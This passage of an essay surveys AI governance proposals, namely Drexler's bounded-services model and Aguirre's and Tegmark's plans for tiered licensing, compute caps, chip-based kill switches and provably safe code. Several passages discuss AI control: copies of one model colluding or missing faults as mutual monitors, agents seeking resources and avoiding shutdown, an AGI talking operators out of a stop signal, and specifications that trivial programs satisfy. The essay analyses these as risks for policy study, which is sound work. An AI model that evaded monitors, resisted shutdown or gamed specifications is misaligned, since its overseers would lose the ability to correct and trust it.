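Shah's expectation has held up better than Drexler's doubts about integration. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Its successors used a single network to translate, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many different services. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument about the complexity of general systems, though not decisively. General agents now seemed to him easier to build than he had thought, and he judged that people were likely to develop them even though services had made them less valuable.

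Drexler kept much of his services model by applying its limits to each role an AI is given instead of to the whole system. Developers can use instructions or further training to make a general model a translator in one job and a code reviewer in another. He was also reassured that language models had learned so much about the world from text and relatively little from acting. That is less reassuring now that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the ability of models such as o3. He also saw a new danger, that a model able to play any character can play an AI that plans to conquer the world.

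In his January 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler models the arrangement on human institutions. Competing AI models draft plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with set budgets and authority, while others monitor the results. Like Karnofsky, Drexler puts a human choice between planning and action. He still considers deceptive AI and human misuse real risks, but he regards them as engineering and governance problems that greater capability doesn't make inevitable.

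Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services. This fairly describes many AI products, but one general model now often provides several of the services. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists important questions he says little about, including the situations in which people would want agents. Gwern's economic argument is mostly about those situations.

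### General models in specialised roles

In 2023 Drexler expected the best general-purpose products to combine several models. The most versatile models would interpret what people want and coordinate the others, and people could monitor and upgrade the parts separately. By January 2026 he thought such compound systems had become dominant, citing a 2024 observation by Berkeley AI Research that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. That observation supports the division of labour in his model, but it gives little evidence about whether each service is bounded, because the components can themselves be general models.

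General models now also do some of the work of AI research. Drexler's most striking examples in 2023 were language models that helped train other language models, for instance by writing training examples or giving feedback on answers. This fits his account of research automation well, since a model can help train another without changing itself.

Assigning a general model to a role limits it less firmly than a specialised design would. A general model working as a translator may write code if somebody changes its instructions, which a program that can only translate will never do. Drexler points out that adapting a model to a role can make it cheaper and more reliable. This gives developers a commercial reason to adapt models, but it doesn't require them to remove abilities that the role doesn't need.

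The systems may also become less effective at checking each other. Drexler himself says that similar histories make collusion easier, and a designer and a critic that run on the same general model share nearly all of their training. He wrote in 2023 that developers can make such copies differ through further training and instructions, and need not let them communicate or keep memories. But two copies could miss the same fault without colluding if their shared training never taught them to notice it. Critics built on a different model would be a stronger check.

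A service that receives only the inputs for its own task cannot learn bad behavior from other services, but it also cannot learn from their good work. Developers therefore have a reason to give services more information than Drexler's design would allow.

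## Aguirre's and Tegmark's plan to keep AI within tool limits by law

Drexler hopes developers will keep building bounded services because they already do so. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark expect competition to push companies towards AGI, so they want governments to set limits. Aguirre would restrict how much computation companies use and which properties they combine in one system. Tegmark would require companies to show, before releasing a system, that people can control it.

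### Where three properties meet

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). A system can be strong in two of these and still lack the third:

- A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but it only drives.
- A personal assistant that handles email and travel unsupervised is autonomous and general, but it may be no expert at anything.
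- OpenAI's o3, used only to answer questions, is general and skilled, but a person has to act on its answers.

Each gap gives people some control over the system. They can keep the car off roads it cannot handle, catch the assistant's mistakes and ignore o3's advice. A system in the triple intersection has no such gap. It could replace workers entirely, which is why companies want it. Like Bostrom, Aguirre expects any highly competent agent to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Such an agent could then design better versions of itself. Aguirre compares the person in charge to a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than the executive does.

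He doesn't think obedience would make AGI safe. A government that saw a rival about to obtain an obedient AGI would have strong reasons to steal or destroy it, even at the risk of war.

### Four legal measures

Aguirre measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and its speed in FLOP per second. By his estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. He proposes four measures:

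- **Reporting.** Companies would report the computation behind every model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. The second figure corresponds to roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- **Caps.** No AI output could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both numbers.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems in the triple intersection would pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Weak, narrow or passive systems would have a safe harbour, meaning that the ordinary rules of fault would apply to them.
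- **Licensing.** A regulator would sort systems into five tiers with increasingly strict requirements.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
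| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) contains an earlier version of the tiers, with AlphaFold and GPT-3 in tier 1 and o3 in tier 2. Aguirre wants to start with liability, because legislators can clarify it without first writing detailed technical standards.

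### Enforcing the caps through chips

Anybody can copy software, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. Aguirre therefore proposes that chip makers build the limits into the hardware.

Each chip would hold a secret key with which it signs messages. Chips in a large cluster would report their work to a remote "governor" and stop after a set amount of computation unless the governor renewed their permission, so withholding permission would switch the system off. The hardware could also refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. The delay before a signed reply arrives would show roughly where a chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip is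 at most 300 kilometres away. Apple already uses similar technology to lock stolen phones remotely.

A company might try to get round the cap by training a huge model, using its answers to train a small one, and reporting only the small one's computation. Aguirre's accounting rules would add the large model's computation to the small model's total.

### Tegmark's case for safety standards

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He would regulate it much as the United States regulates medicines, which manufacturers can't sell until they satisfy the regulator. AGI would stay off the market because nobody yet knows how to control it, and a company that learned how could make large profits. The rules would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI, as existing rules do for research that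 could cause a pandemic.

Tegmark was answering people who want the United States and its allies to reach AGI before China. He argues that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds a machine that nobody can control. The American and Chinese governments therefore each have a selfish reason to restrain their own companies, and once both have done so, they have a joint interest in making other countries follow.

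This argument holds only if both governments believe that AGI would escape control. A government that thinks its own engineers could control AGI still has a reason to race, and only evidence that they couldn't would persuade it otherwise. A government that expects its rival to build AGI anyway also has a reason to race, but Aguirre's proposed monitoring of chips could reassure it.

Tegmark wants that evidence in numbers, as in aviation, where he says the permitted failure rate of a jet engine is below 0.0001% per hour. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need to run it for about three million hours without a failure. They would also have to know what counts as a failure. Relins and Birks (2026) make this point about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A face-matching program is either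 right or wrong, so its developers can calculate an error rate. But a general model's summary of a case has no agreed standard of correctness, and it can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

### Code that comes with a proof

Mathematical proof could give stronger assurance than testing. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that people use their most powerful neural networks to write ordinary software rather than deploy the networks themselves. A person writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. The AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple checker verifies the proof. Tegmark says the checker needs only about 300 lines of Python, so people can trust the result even if the program and the proof are too long to read. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to steer a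 rocket, people would ask him to write a steering program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, tested how often language models could write both a program and a proof that it met a given specification. The models usually had five attempts and could use the checker's error messages to revise their answers. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust with the verifier Verus, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find much of each proof automatically, whereas in Lean the model has to construct it.

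Later models did much better. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with GPT-5.4, which solved 24.6% in roughly the original setup and 60.3% when it could reason at length, search a library of known results and build on its earlier attempts. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 prove 1,007 existing Rust programs correct (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). It proved all 1,325 theorems at a median cost of $1.20 each.

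Opus 5.5 started from finished programs and specifications, which makes this an easier task than Tegmark's. Writing the specification may now be the hard part. When the benchmark's creators tested GPT-5.5, it wrote a correct program from a plain description 92% of the time but a correct specification only 48% of the time. It did the whole job, including the proof, for 5% of problems. A proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof will be valid. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own benchmark that allowed such trivial solutions.

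Control over AGI is far harder to specify than sorting. Engineers might prove that a program stops sending commands when it receives a stop signal. In its standards, the Future of Life Institute asks for proof that an AGI will never resist being turned off. That proof would have to rule out the AGI talking its operator out of sending the signal, and nobody has formally defined that kind of resistance. Aguirre accepts that proofs about code currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. Verified code is therefore a promising way to build software for rockets or encryption, and to restrict what a model can access, but it doesn't yet provide the proof of control that Tegmark's plan would require for AGI.

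### How long a compute cap would last

A fixed cap weakens as developers learn to do more with less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a company could do with 10^27 FLOP what had once taken about 98 times as much (2.5^5). To keep the same systems out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Aguirre's reporting requirement starts. He concedes that a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved this quickly.

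The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half the cap. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. Hardware will do little to slow this growth. Lee (2025) reports that today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If each run takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that site could reach the cap in about a week.

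Many of the best models were trained with far less computation than the cap allows. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply noted that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest may have used more. Aguirre's accounting might also give higher totals, because it includes the computation other models used to produce training data. Even so, his cap would probably have allowed most of these models.

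Some models might even escape strict liability. Aguirre offers a safe harbour to any model below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. If regulators set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for training, a company could claim the safe harbour for an autonomous, general and expert model simply because its training used less compute than that. Regulators could choose a lower threshold, but then they would have to supervise many more companies and computers.

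The cap on speed has a similar weakness. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that hardware can get much better at running models without a matching rise in FLOP per second. Regulators also may not know how much computation went into a model. Developers have disclosed so little about some training runs that Epoch AI had to estimate the computation from benchmark scores. Aguirre's reporting rule would fix that and would remain useful even if the caps failed.

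### What the tiers miss

Aguirre concedes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent. This can take little work. For example, the researchers who more than doubled GPT-5.4's score on the Lean tasks did not retrain it.

The tiers allow for this by counting a system as autonomous if somebody can easily make it so. That closes a loophole, but few general models then count as passive. By this definition, o3 might belong in tier 3, and so might Claude Opus 5.5, which is general, proves theorems at an expert level and works through long tasks by itself. A law that Aguirre designed to stop companies from reaching the triple intersection would now apply to products that people already use, and he warns that it is exceedingly difficult to withdraw a capability once it has spread. He suggests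 training models with a limited ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do, though both would lack some of what customers pay for.

Counting properties can also understate the danger of a narrow system. An expert virology program that only answers questions could help somebody design a dangerous virus, but it is strong only in intelligence, so it falls in tier 1 and faces no requirements before training. Aguirre says in a footnote that such a program should probably go in a higher tier. The compute rules would not cover it either. By his figures, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, so a biology model could use 50,000 times as much computation as AlphaFold and only just reach the reporting threshold.

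Regulators would therefore need separate rules for dangerous fields. Aguirre also wants strong restrictions on publishing powerful models for anyone to download, because users can usually remove the models' safeguards. These restrictions would protect the public from misuse, but he also worries that they would leave more power with the companies that control access.

### States and firms that break the rules

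A small group of countries could supervise most of the world's AI chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But export controls, which also depend on tracking chips, have let some through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chips that need regular permission to run would be less useful to smugglers than today's chips.

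A state that makes its own chips can leave those features out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own Ascend chips and has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Based on Lee's forecast for Colossus 2, the Huawei site could do about three GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate it would need well over a year to reach Aguirre's cap, but only about two months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Chip controls could therefore make it hard to cheat on a very large run, but they offer much less protection if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model. Aguirre's plan depends on China willingly imposing the same requirements on its own manufacturers.

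### What society would give up

Aguirre thinks that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". Biologists, chemists and doctors could use powerful tools, combined if necessary into larger systems like Drexler's. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that humanity can build AGI later if it waits, whereas it may not be able to undo a disaster. Tegmark thinks beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. More than a billion people will die in that time. Nobody knows how many of them AGI could have saved, but the number could be very large.

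AlphaFold is Aguirre's best example, a narrow system that used little computation and won its creators a Nobel Prize. The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test of his case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That wave included a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. General models also lead on mathematical benchmarks, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*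 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds the record.

A system that works on a research problem for days looks much more like tier 3 than like AlphaFold. If Aguirre's rules had been in force, its developer would have needed approval before training the underlying model, and mathematicians might not have the proof yet. Specialised systems may be able to do some of this work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark for Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, although verifying code is very different from settling a famous conjecture.

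Mathematics is well suited to Bostrom's safeguard for oracles, which is to check the answer instead of trusting the system that gave it. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof, for example, has been verified in the proof checker Lean. A laboratory could confine an AI that writes proofs and release only those that pass the checker. This would meet Karnofsky's rule against execution, though Aguirre would still want the model approved before anyone trained it. Checking is slower in medicine, because a new drug needs years of human trials whether a person or an AI designed it.

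### What governments have adopted

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to Aguirre's plan. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce serious risks. Aguirre proposes the same threshold for reporting, but the Act sets no upper limit. Aguirre also objects that the Act exempts military AI and doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the government has since rescinded it.

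Two other proposals are public statements with no legal force. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes the same two conditions to Tegmark. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain intends to seek such an agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency.
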